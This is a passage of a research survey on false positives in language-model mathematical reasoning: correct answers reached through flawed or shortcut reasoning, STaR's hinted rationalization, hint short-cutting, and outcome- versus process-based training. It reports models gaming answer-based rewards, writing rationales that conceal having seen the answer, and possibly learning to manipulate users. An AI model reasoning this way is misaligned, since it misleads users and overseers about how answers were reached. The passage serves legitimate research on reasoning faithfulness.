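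### False positives under repeated sampling in 2025

Minerva was a single model, and Lewkowycz and colleagues read at most 125 solutions. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false positives persisted in newer models and under better ways of choosing among samples. The study used three of Meta's general-purpose Llama models (3 to 70 billion parameters) and three of Alibaba's specialised mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 to 72 billion). The problems were 100 from MATH, 90 from AIME and 100 from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems.

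The researchers drew up to 256 samples per problem and tested several ways of choosing an answer. In best-of-N selection, a reward model scores every sample and the program keeps the highest. In a weighted vote, each sample counts in proportion to its score. They also tried two search methods in which a reward model guides the solution one step at a time. People then read the selected solutions that had correct final answers. They marked a solution as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, used faulty logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept, but were allowed to ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer.

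More sampling raised accuracy, but the gap between the automatic score and the score for sound solutions persisted at every number of samples Wang and colleagues checked and with every selection method. One would expect this from a reward model that cannot reliably distinguish sound solutions from lucky ones.

The false positive rate again rose with difficulty. For the largest Qwen model, it was lowest on MATH and highest on Omni-MATH. False positives were longer than the average solution with a correct answer, by 63% on MATH, 20% on AIME and 45% on Omni-MATH. A longer solution has more steps that could be wrong, but harder problems also need longer solutions, so length may only be a sign of difficulty. Wang and colleagues pointed out that false positives were shorter but more common on Omni-MATH than on AIME.

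Specialisation mattered more than size. On AIME, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower false positive rate than the Llama model with 70 billion. Wang and colleagues traced this to the larger model's skipped steps and faulty logic. In an example from an earlier version of their paper, the large Llama model had to find a remainder after division by 1,000. It wrote seven headed steps describing what it would calculate, did none of the calculations, and gave the correct answer, 245. A random guess would have had a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The answer may well have been in the model's training data, since the contest took place before its release.

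Two other examples show how hard the reading rule was to apply. In one, the model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 (about 3.847). It calculated the sum as 3.31758 and correctly concluded that the whole-number part is 3. In the other, the model needed the last digit of a tower of powers with 24 levels but used only four, which gives the same last digit, 6. Neither error affected the answer, so the rule would have allowed the readers to ignore both, but Wang and colleagues presented the solutions as false positives.

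Exact false-positive rates are available for two versions of the smallest Qwen model, both tested with best-of-256 on AIME. One was the standard version, and the other had been trained by rewarding correct final answers. The reward-trained version got 27 of the 90 problems right and the standard version got 25. But seven of the 27 solutions were false positives (25.9%), compared with four of the 25 (16.0%), so the reward-trained version had 20 sound solutions and the standard version had 21. A difference of three false positives is weak evidence about the training, but it does show that false positives can reverse a close ranking.

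Wang and colleagues also compared pass@256 with best-of-256 for the largest Qwen model on AIME. The gap between the two was wide under automatic grading but much narrower when only sound solutions counted. A wide gap is usually read as room for a better reward model to improve the choice, but even a perfect one could not have picked a sound solution to many of the extra problems at pass@256, because the samples contained none.

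The last test used a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 system. It is a reasoning model, which writes a long private draft before the answer it shows the user. With a weighted vote over 64 samples, it got 69 of the 90 AIME problems right, and only two of those 69 displayed solutions contained errors. The private draft was correct in both cases.

Two in 69 is under 3%, far below the rates for the smaller models, but the comparison is not fair. Wang and colleagues wrote that many of the displayed solutions left out critical details, which made the reasoning hard to check. Skipped steps counted as false positives for the other models. The low figure may therefore mean that the model reasoned better, showed less of its reasoning, or both.

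### Errors and shortcuts on the hardest problems of 2026

By 2026 MATH had become too easy for the leading models, and researchers looked for false positives on harder benchmarks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. Of the 154 solutions with correct final answers, 24 (16%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 22%) contained an error in the reasoning. This figure is not directly comparable with Minerva's because the problems are in physics, but it shows that far more capable models produced false positives at twice Minerva's average rate on questions that were hard for them.

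Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured a broader category, which they called solution hacking. A solution is a hack if it reaches the correct answer but uses a shortcut in place of the step the problem is meant to test. The model may search for the answer numerically, try candidates until one fits, extend a pattern from a few cases, or recall a formula or an answer and check only that it is consistent with the question. In one mathematical example, a model had to find the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It presented a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and applied it to 1,038.

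A hack, such as a numerical search for a root, may contain no mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model can derive the answer. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with correct answers, it passed 15% of the hacks and flagged 53% of the other solutions for small slips. Hacks therefore fall under the incomplete-reasoning part of the definition of a false positive, and counting wrong steps will miss some of them.

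The definition depends on what a problem is supposed to test, and people can disagree about that. The main mathematical example in the paper asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, got about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until a run of six gave the right product. Ren and colleagues called this a hack because the search replaced the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so if the six numbers are prime and their product matches, they must be the answer. Many mathematicians would accept the solution as complete.

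The rates rose steeply with difficulty. Three language models voting as judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. For mathematics alone, the figures were 0.5%, 38.3% and 41.3%. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so they are not false positive rates. The harder sets also included solutions from some weaker models. For the newest model in each family alone, the overall rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

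The share of correct answers that were hacks is closer to a false positive rate. Across eleven models, it ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% on contest and Humanity's Last Exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Correct answers | Hacks among correct answers | Correct and not hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
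| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The two weakest models have the highest shares of hacks, as expected when sound solutions are rare. Among the stronger models, accuracy is a poor guide to sound reasoning. GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers but ranks third once hacks are removed. Newer versions of a model usually, but not always, hacked less. In a separate comparison, the share of all Claude Opus solutions flagged as hacks fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

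These rates depend on how accurate the judges were. Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions and found that the judges caught 61% of the hacks, so they described all their rates as lower bounds. But the judges also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts had passed. If both error rates applied everywhere, the judges would overcount hacks whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks. The 17% rate cannot apply to the easy solutions, though, because the judges flagged only 2.2% of them.

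A separate correction, based on the experts' labels and an earlier version of the judge, raised the estimate for mathematics from 31% to about 37% for the three models the experts had checked. This supports the claim of an undercount, but it again covers all solutions, not just those with correct answers, so the shares among correct answers could be too low or too high.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the models could have solved the problems without shortcuts. They told GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that shortcuts would earn no credit and that they could decline to answer. On the mathematics problems, the strictest version of this instruction cut the share of correct answers from 52.8% to 44.0%, and the models declined to answer 27.7% of the time. The share that were correct and reached without shortcuts fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%. That share should have risen if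 the models had been able to derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts. On the contest problems alone, it rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under a milder instruction, so some of the shortcuts there had replaced derivations the models could write.

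## How the Self-Taught Reasoner learned from answers it was given

False positives on a benchmark inflate a model's score. When researchers train a model on its own solutions, the false positives also become examples for it to imitate. Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J this way because datasets with written reasoning were expensive to make, while datasets with only questions and answers were common. They supplied about ten worked examples, and the model wrote the rest of the reasoning traces, which the paper calls rationales.

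### The training loop

Each round of STaR has five steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for every training problem, using greedy decoding.
2. A program keeps the rationales whose answers match the reference answers.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. The program keeps it if it ends in the correct answer. This step is called rationalization.
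4. The program deletes the hint from these examples, as if the model had solved the problems unaided.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on both sets of rationales, and the resulting model begins the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Without the hints, the model would learn only from problems it could already solve, and it would stop improving once it solved no new ones.

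The form of the hint depended on the task. For CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the hint was the word "CORRECT" next to the right option. For example, it marked "grocery cart" as the answer to where you put your grapes just before checking out. For addition, the prompt included the correct sum before the model wrote its scratchpad.

Zelikman and colleagues restarted training from the original GPT-J in every round to avoid overfitting. Later researchers have disagreed about this choice. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), who developed a more efficient version of the method called *AdaSTaR*, found that continuing from the latest model raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%.

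### What the reward counts

Zelikman and colleagues described STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning with the objective

$$J=\sum_i\sum_{\hat r_i,\hat y_i}p_M(\hat r_i,\hat y_i\mid x_i)\,R(\hat y_i,y_i).$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a problem and *y*ᵢ its reference answer, while *r̂*ᵢ and *ŷ*ᵢ are the rationale and answer that the model *M* writes. The formula multiplies the probability of each rationale and answer pair by a reward *R*, which is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so *J* is the expected number of training problems the model gets right. The reward does not depend on the quality of the rationale.

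To increase *J*, training changes the model's parameters in the direction of the gradient:

$$\nabla J=\sum_i\sum_{\hat r_i,\hat y_i}p_M(\hat r_i,\hat y_i\mid x_i)\,R(\hat y_i,y_i)\,\nabla\log p_M(\hat r_i,\hat y_i\mid x_i).$$

A wrong answer multiplies the solution's term in the gradient by 0, which has the same effect as discarding the solution. A right answer multiplies it by 1, so the update makes the whole solution more probable, including any wrong steps. STaR only approximates this gradient, because it uses one greedy solution per problem instead of random samples and makes several updates on the same data.

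The hint changes which rationales the model is likely to write. Without it, the model draws a rationale from *p*(*r* | *x*), the distribution of rationales given only the problem. With it, the model draws from a distribution that also depends on the answer, *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*). Bayes' rule relates the two:

$$p(r\mid x,y)=\frac{p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

The factor *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) gives more weight to rationales that tend to end in the correct answer, whether or not they are sound. Sampling many solutions without a hint and keeping the correct ones produces exactly this distribution, but it takes much more computation than using a hint when the model is rarely right. GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, so it would have needed more than 100 samples on average for each success.

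However, a model that has read the answer in its prompt does not follow Bayes' rule exactly. It can write any rationale and then copy the answer, so a matching answer is weaker evidence that the steps are right. Zelikman and colleagues saw some of this on addition problems. A wrong scratchpad was extremely likely to lead to a wrong sum when the model worked without the answer, but less likely to when the prompt included it.

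GPT-J often failed to reach the answer even with the hint. In the final CommonsenseQA training set, rationalization supplied 8.5% of the problems, or about 39% of those the model had failed on its own. On GSM8K, it supplied 0.5% of the problems, or less than 1% of the failures. If the model had copied the hints, nearly all of its rationales for the failed problems would have passed the check for a correct final answer.

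### What the answer filter lets through

CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues noted that simple rules, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, are right about 30% of the time without any reasoning.

Before training, GPT-J answered 36.6% of the questions correctly when it wrote rationales. Under the formula for chance successes, about 43% of those correct answers would be lucky if its unsound rationales reached the right answer no more often than random guessing, and about 74% if they did as well as the simple rules. The first training set may therefore have contained nearly as many bad rationales as good ones, or more bad ones than good.

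Training raised accuracy, which should lower the share of lucky answers, but the model may also have become better at choosing options without using its rationales. Zelikman and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-J to answer directly, without rationales, and it scored 60.0%. The answer filter cannot distinguish correct answers reached this way from those reached through sound reasoning.

The chance of a lucky answer is even higher on yes-or-no questions, and Zelikman and colleagues warned that such tasks would yield many poor rationales. Koh and colleagues later tested STaR on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. It scored 53.4%, little better than guessing. But a version that continued training from the latest model scored 94.2% with the same filter, so lucky answers alone do not explain STaR's low score.

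On GSM8K, where lucky answers should be rarer, Zelikman and colleagues compared the number of calculation steps in the model's and the human solutions to training problems. The numbers matched a little over half the time, and when they differed, the model usually used fewer steps. Model solutions that were much shorter than the human ones typically reached the right answer by accident, despite mistakes in the reasoning. Such solutions pass the filter and become training data, but Zelikman and colleagues did not count how many there were.

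Length alone would be a poor filter, though, because a short solution can be sound. In one problem, a van carries 180 bottles, of which 40 contain only cider, 80 only beer and the rest a mixture. The driver leaves half of each kind at the first house, and the task is to find how many bottles that house gets. The human solution takes seven steps. GPT-J divided 180 by 2 and answered 90, which is sound because half of each kind adds up to half of the total.

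Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more solutions at higher temperatures, such as 0.5 and 0.7, as an alternative to giving hints. The resulting models were consistently worse than models trained without hints. The higher-temperature samples contained many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and training on them kept the models from generalizing. On addition, the scratchpads became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

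This is surprising in addition, where a wrong scratchpad seldom leads to the right sum. The model may have learned to add without its scratchpad. A baseline trained without scratchpads reached 76.3% on sums of one to five digits, so GPT-J could do much of the arithmetic directly. A model that can do this gets the full reward for a correct sum even if its scratchpad is meaningless.

Koh and colleagues found that the choice of problems also affects how often STaR reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning. They took 100 rationales with correct answers from each of two versions of STaR and had GPT-4o mark the ones with faulty reasoning. The version that favoured harder problems had 9% more of these false positives on average across four datasets. In one false positive, the problem said that a block has 6 houses and that a mailman must deliver 24 pieces of junk mail to each block. The model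 mistakenly wrote that there were 6 blocks, but it still divided 24 by 6 and got the correct answer of 4 pieces per house.

Favouring harder problems also cut average accuracy over six datasets from 75.9% to 68.3%. Nearly all of this drop came from CLadder, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 52.4%. On the other five datasets the average fell by less than one point, so a moderate rise in false positives does not always reduce accuracy much.

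Training only on successes could also make a model overconfident. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their answers were correct and took the probability of "yes" as their confidence. In a Qwen-3 model with four billion parameters, STaR increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.093 to 0.273. Yeom and colleagues attributed the increase to the lack of failed solutions in the training data. However, the gap changed by less than 0.03 in the other five models, and shrank slightly in three of them. STaR's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 3.7.

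### What the hints added

Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR with and without rationalization. The table shows the results for GPT-J.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no rationales | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Worked examples in the prompt, with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
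| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement came from answer filtering, but rationalization added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, or about 45 of the 1,221 questions in the development set. This brought GPT-J close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The share of training problems that GPT-J solved without a hint also rose from 69.7% to 78.2%, so learning from the hinted rationales may have helped it with other questions.

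The benefit of hints depended on whether the models also saw the worked examples during fine-tuning, as they did for the figures in the table. When Zelikman and colleagues left those examples out, rationalization raised CommonsenseQA accuracy by nine points, from 60.9% to 69.9%. Hints and worked examples therefore provided some of the same benefit.

On GSM8K, the 0.6-point difference is about eight of 1,319 test problems, well within the range of chance. Rationalization supplied only about 37 training problems, and the run that used it went on for ten more rounds. Zelikman and colleagues said rationalization did not substantially improve performance on this task.

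Hints helped most with addition. With rationalization, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round. Without it, the model learned in stages and generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. With hints, it could learn several lengths at once, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums of one to five digits right. When Zelikman and colleagues continued training with longer numbers, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which were not in its training data.

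A scratchpad for addition has a fixed form, and every digit in it follows from the digits above. A model given the sum therefore has few ways to write a plausible but irrelevant scratchpad. It has many more ways to write plausible but irrelevant reasoning for word problems and questions about everyday life.

Later results for mathematics were less favourable to rationalization. Koh and colleagues turned it off for GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of word problems, because it "meaningfully degrades performance". Many later versions of STaR drop the hints and draw more samples instead, the option that Zelikman and colleagues had rejected.

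*AdaSTaR* suggests that neither giving hints nor making more attempts is always better. One version of STaR made two attempts per problem, the second with a hint if the first failed, and another made five attempts without hints. The version with hints scored between 0.4 and 14.2 points higher on all four non-mathematical datasets, but the versions differed there in both the number of attempts and the use of hints, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. On the two mathematical datasets, where neither version used hints, five attempts beat two by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on SVAMP.

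### Rationales that do not support their answers

An appendix to the STaR paper lists faulty rationales from CommonsenseQA that all end in the correct answer. The most common kind states, without giving a reason, that the answer must have some property and that one option has it. For a question about what someone might get from learning about science, the rationale was that learning about science would increase knowledge, and the model's answer was "increased knowledge". A few rationales omit even these claims. One restates a question about where to gain knowledge outside school and then answers "meeting".

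Other rationales make true statements that do not support the answer. One question says that a squirrel ran up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, then correctly answered "tree". In other cases it made a claim about a person named in the question, such as that James would feel exhilaration from heights, when the rationale required a general claim about people.

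Zelikman and colleagues called the most serious failure "hint short-cutting". It appeared in experiments where they included some hints in the training data so that the model would not lose the ability to use them. One question asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and the reference answer, a train station. The model wrote, "The airport is a place where people can wait for flights", then answered "train station".

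The only argument in this rationale supports the airport, but the hinted answer was "train station". The model had apparently learned that the hinted answer was always right, so it could give that answer regardless of its argument. The rationale still passes the answer filter. Once the program deletes the hint, the training example contains an argument for the airport followed by the answer "train station", with nothing to explain the switch. A model trained on many such examples would learn that its answer need not follow from its reasoning.

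It is also a bad question, because an airport is at least as sensible an answer. Zelikman and colleagues used it as an example of the dataset's ambiguity. Hints are especially risky on questions like this, because a model that reasons well will often fail to give the reference answer and, once given the hint, will have to justify an answer that has no good justification.

A model can fail this way without being trained on hints. Zelikman and colleagues also printed ten random rationalizations that GPT-J wrote before any fine-tuning. Asked where the courthouse of an American town is likely to be, the model wrote about the capital city, one of the wrong options, then gave the hinted answer, "center of town". Three of the other rationalizations only restate the question and then give the answer.

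Many of the ten rationalizations argue that the answer must have a certain property and that the correct option has it. Zelikman and colleagues considered this a fairly standard form of argument, but because GPT-J had first answered these questions incorrectly, they thought it looked more like template-matching than reasoning. They judged the rationalizations to be similar in quality to the rationales GPT-J wrote without hints.

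Because STaR rewards whatever leads to the reference answers, it can also strengthen social biases that help the model guess them. Zelikman and colleagues warned that rationalization could make this worse by eliciting biased answers that the model would not have given on its own. They also acknowledged that a model might choose its answer first and then write a rationale to justify it.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

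Zelikman and colleagues also had people compare rationales for 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training with STaR. Each question had three rationales, one from GPT-J before training, one from GPT-J after training and one written by a person. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the three rationales for ten of the questions.

The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the earlier one than below it (*p* = .039). If each worker made ten comparisons, the split was probably 113 to 87. A one-sided test on that split gives about the published *p*-value, while a two-sided test gives about .08. Both tests treat the 200 comparisons as independent, although they came from only 20 people. This is modest evidence that training improved the rationales.

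The workers preferred STaR's rationales to the human ones by a wider margin, 74% (*p* < .001), but the human ones were a poor standard. They came from an existing crowdsourced dataset in which "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times as an explanation. Zelikman and colleagues did not conclude from the result that STaR's rationales were human-level.

The study did not test rationalization, because the STaR rationales came from a model trained without it. It also did not test whether the explanations were valid. Workers were instructed to treat the marked answer as correct, even if another was more reasonable, and to rank the explanations by how well they justified it, so a fluent argument for a questionable answer could rank highly.

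Some of STaR's rationales reached the right answer through bad reasoning. One question asks what emotion committing murder induces, and the reference answer is fear. The model wrote that someone who feels fear is likely to want to avoid committing murder, then answered "fear". This model had never trained on rationalizations, so answer filtering alone did not prevent such mismatches between reasoning and answer.

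### Later training with the answer in view

Researchers still train models on reasoning written by a model that was given the answer. The results depend on how much that model was given and on what the trained model could already do.

The most favourable evidence comes from a small model on problems it could almost never solve. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several solutions to a problem and rewards those that do better than the rest. If every solution fails, GRPO has nothing to reward, so Zhou and colleagues showed the model the final answer, had it write an explanation, and trained it to produce that explanation from the question alone.

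They trained a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters on MATH. On level 5 problems, pass@4 was 2% with ordinary GRPO, 12% with GRPO using expert-written solutions, and 23% with GRPO using the model's own explanations. Before this training, the model's pass@128 was only 9%, so the explanations helped it with problems it rarely solved even in 128 attempts.

Zhou and colleagues gave two reasons for this. The explanations resemble text the model would write anyway, so it can learn from them more easily than from expert solutions. The explanations also make the correct answer more likely than the model's usual attempts do. Suppose half of a model's possible rationales lead to the correct answer 80% of the time and half do so 20% of the time, for an average of 50%. Weighting the rationales by Bayes' rule makes the better half four times as common as the worse half, which raises the average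 to 68%.

This calculation assumes that the model uses the answer exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and it measures success by the final answer, so it does not show that the explanations are sound. To check the explanations, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare them with ordinary attempts, and it marked more steps as correct in the explanations. But in the example they printed, one of the steps marked as correct is only a statement that the answer is based on conditional probability, which is close to the empty rationales in the STaR paper. The pass@4 scores also depend only on final answers, so some of the gain may be false positives.

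Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found large losses when they gave a stronger model much more help. Their model was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1. They had it solve problems with and without a complete correct solution in the prompt, then trained copies of it on 800 correct responses of each kind.

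| Test | Before training | Trained on unaided responses | Trained on responses written with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Every response in both training sets had a correct answer, so an answer filter would have accepted them all. Kim and colleagues blamed the loss of words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". In a test on 100 problems, the model used 182.5 of these words per response when it worked unaided and 8.8 when it could see the full solution. The responses also shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, but the rate of these words still fell, from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

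A model that knows the solution has no reason to explore or doubt. If it trains on the reasoning it writes this way, it learns to write confidently about problems whose solutions it does not know. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about textbooks, which print finished proofs but leave out the search that led to them. Their example is a 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about a line rotating around a set of points. The published solution is only a few sentences long, but it starts with a construction whose purpose becomes clear later. Someone who did not already know the solution could hardly have started there.

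The training experiment does not separate the effect of seeing the solution from the effect of training on much shorter responses. The model also received far more help than in STaR, which reveals only the final answer. When Kim and colleagues supplied only the short final version of the solution, without the long draft, the model wrote 12,036 tokens with 159.8 words of doubt, close to what it wrote without help. A final answer alone might therefore do less damage of this kind, but they did not test this.

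*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much a trace depends on an answer the model can see. One measure compares how uncertain the model is about each next token with and without the answer in its prompt. A large difference means the answer guided the writing at every step. Another measure is how much easier the full answer is to predict once the model has read the trace.

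Only 38.0% of traces written with the answer visible scored low on both measures, as ordinary reasoning does. The cutoffs are relative to reference traces that the researchers built, and neither measure is a test of whether the steps are correct. A trace with low scores therefore resembles unaided reasoning but may still contain errors.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer did not help. It slightly reduced the number of words that traces shared with the answer, but the score for step-by-step dependence rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compared the model to a person told not to think of a white bear, who has to keep the bear in mind to avoid it. Having the model write an abstract plan before the trace worked better and raised the share of traces with low scores to 54.8%.

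In the same study, a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters fell from 70.0% to 33.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics test after training on traces written with the answer in view. The training questions came from a general chatbot site and, according to Peng and colleagues, lacked competition-level mathematics, so training on them might have lowered the score however the traces were written. But the score was 44.2% with the planning method and a specially trained teacher, so the way the traces were written accounts for at least some of the loss.

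Peng and colleagues compared answer-guided traces directly with ordinary ones only on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests. Training on ordinary traces gave a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for answer-guided traces. With a different teacher model, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. These gaps are far smaller than the one on AIME, but a judge can accept many different responses to an open-ended task, while a competition problem has one correct answer.

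Despite these findings, developers still instruct models to hide hints. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes a method for training models to check and retry their own work. If a question is too hard for the model that writes the training examples, that model receives a hint. The prompt forbids it to mention the hint and suggests writing that something "does not feel right", trying again, and reasoning towards the hinted answer. A filter removes any response that contains the word "hint". In the remaining traces, the model can appear to notice its own mistake when it had read the answer.

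Other researchers reveal answers to produce bad reasoning on purpose. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training a model as a test case for detection methods. The prompt contains the correct answer and asks for "plausible reasoning" that leads to it. That model always has the answer when it writes, whereas STaR deletes the hint before training, so its model learns to write the same kind of justification for problems whose answers it has not seen.

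## Training on answers compared with training on steps

The STaR experiments showed that a model can improve by imitating its own successful solutions, but they did not test whether imitating soundly reasoned solutions would improve its reasoning. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested this by training copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using either human-written solutions or only the correctness of the model's final answers. The two models were almost equally accurate. But human reviewers found reasoning mistakes in 11.4% of the correct answers from the model trained on human-written solutions, compared with 19.8% for the model trained only on answer correctness.

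The experiment does not show that training on answers made the model's reasoning worse. Later studies of larger training runs suggest that the reasoning behind correct answers can improve when models are rewarded for correct answers, although many of those answers are still reached through wrong reasoning.

### Two ways to train one model

Uesato and colleagues trained the process-based version by imitation alone, fine-tuning the model on 7,118 human solutions for slightly more than two passes.

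The outcome-based version followed STaR without the hints. It began with the untrained model and five worked examples in the prompt. Each round used every correct solution out of 96 attempts per problem. The researchers ran five rounds and chose the model with the fewest wrong final answers on the test problems. Apart from the five examples, training used no human-written solutions. It needed one to four tokens of human labelling per problem, while imitation needed hundreds.

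A third model combined the methods. It started from the imitation model and then trained on its own correct solutions, using one chosen at random per problem in each round instead of all of them.

At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem at a temperature of 1.0. Majority voting determined the final answer, and raters read one randomly chosen solution that ended in that answer.

### How the raters counted mistakes

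The raters saw the problem, the reference solution from GSM8K and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test and became raters. For each model, two raters checked solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly.

The trace error rate is the average of the two raters' rates. Uesato and colleagues also gave a range, from the share of traces in which both raters found a mistake to the share in which at least one did. The last two columns of the table combine the average with each model's accuracy to give shares of all test problems.

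| Training | Correct final answer | Trace error rate | Correct answer, flawed trace | Correct answer, no mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 77.7% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) | 8.9% | 68.8% |
| Final answers | 76.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) | 15.1% | 61.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | 79.8% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) | 9.7% | 70.1% |

The first two models differ by 1.2 points in accuracy but by more than seven points in the share of problems they solved without a marked mistake. They would have scored nearly the same on a benchmark that checked only final answers.

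The ranges overlap, but they measure disagreement between raters, not sampling error. For the answer-trained model, the two raters disagreed on 24% of the traces. Of the traces that at least one rater marked as containing a mistake, both marked only a quarter. Even so, this model did about 1.7 times worse than the imitation model under every counting rule.

If the 200 problems are independent, the gap between the averages is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But counting only the mistakes that both raters found shrinks the gap to 3.1 points, which chance could easily produce.

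### Whether answer training caused the mistakes

The researchers did not measure the prompted model's trace error rate before training, so they could not show that training on answers made the reasoning worse. The rate was probably high, since they wrote that early samples had "many trace errors" and discarded each round's samples before the next for this reason.

The formula for expected false positives also suggests that the false positive rate fell. With greedy decoding, answer training raised accuracy from 45.7% to 63.6%. If flawed solutions were as likely to reach the right answer after training as before, it would have roughly halved the false positive rate.

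PaLM is the only prompted model in the DeepMind comparison with a trace error rate, which is 14.0%. This rate is not a usable baseline because PaLM is a different model. The rate may also not describe PaLM, since it equals the seven imperfect traces in 50 that Wei and colleagues had reported for LaMDA in their chain-of-thought paper.

The third model offers a cleaner test of whether answer training damages reasoning, because its trace error rate is known both before and after that training. The rate rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not statistically significant. With 200 problems per model, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about six. Accuracy also rose, so the share of problems solved without a marked mistake went up slightly.

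The large gap between the first two models has other possible causes. The imitation model learned from examples written by people and the answer-trained model from examples written by an error-prone model, so the quality of the examples differed. The raters could also see the reference solution, whose style the imitation model had learned. An unfamiliar layout may have counted against the answer-trained model; for example, a rater marked a blank line as a mistake.

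The sampling method may also have added poor examples. Zelikman and colleagues had found that higher temperatures more often produced correct answers with bad reasoning, and STaR used greedy decoding. Uesato and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for testing and for training their reward models. They did not report the temperature for the solutions used to train the answer-trained model, but it was probably the same.

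The prompted model was right 45.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 22.3% of the time with single samples. If its flawed solutions were equally likely to reach the right answer in both cases, sampling would have made the share of false positives in the first training set about three times as high as with greedy decoding.

Keeping every correct solution from 96 attempts adds sound solutions as well as lucky ones, so it does not by itself raise the share of lucky solutions. However, it also adds more problems that the model can only get right by luck.

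The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that, on grade-school problems, imitating human steps gave cleaner traces than this form of answer training, at about the same accuracy. The cleaner traces did not help on harder problems. On 633 prealgebra problems from MATH, the imitation model got 67.6% wrong and the answer-trained model got 65.7% wrong.

Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of training to differ more outside mathematics, in tasks where bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. An assistant trained on users' satisfaction ratings, for example, might learn to manipulate the users.

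### Miracle steps in a model trained on answers

By 2025, developers were training on answers at a much larger scale through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answers. Unlike STaR, common versions of this method also make solutions that fail this check less probable.

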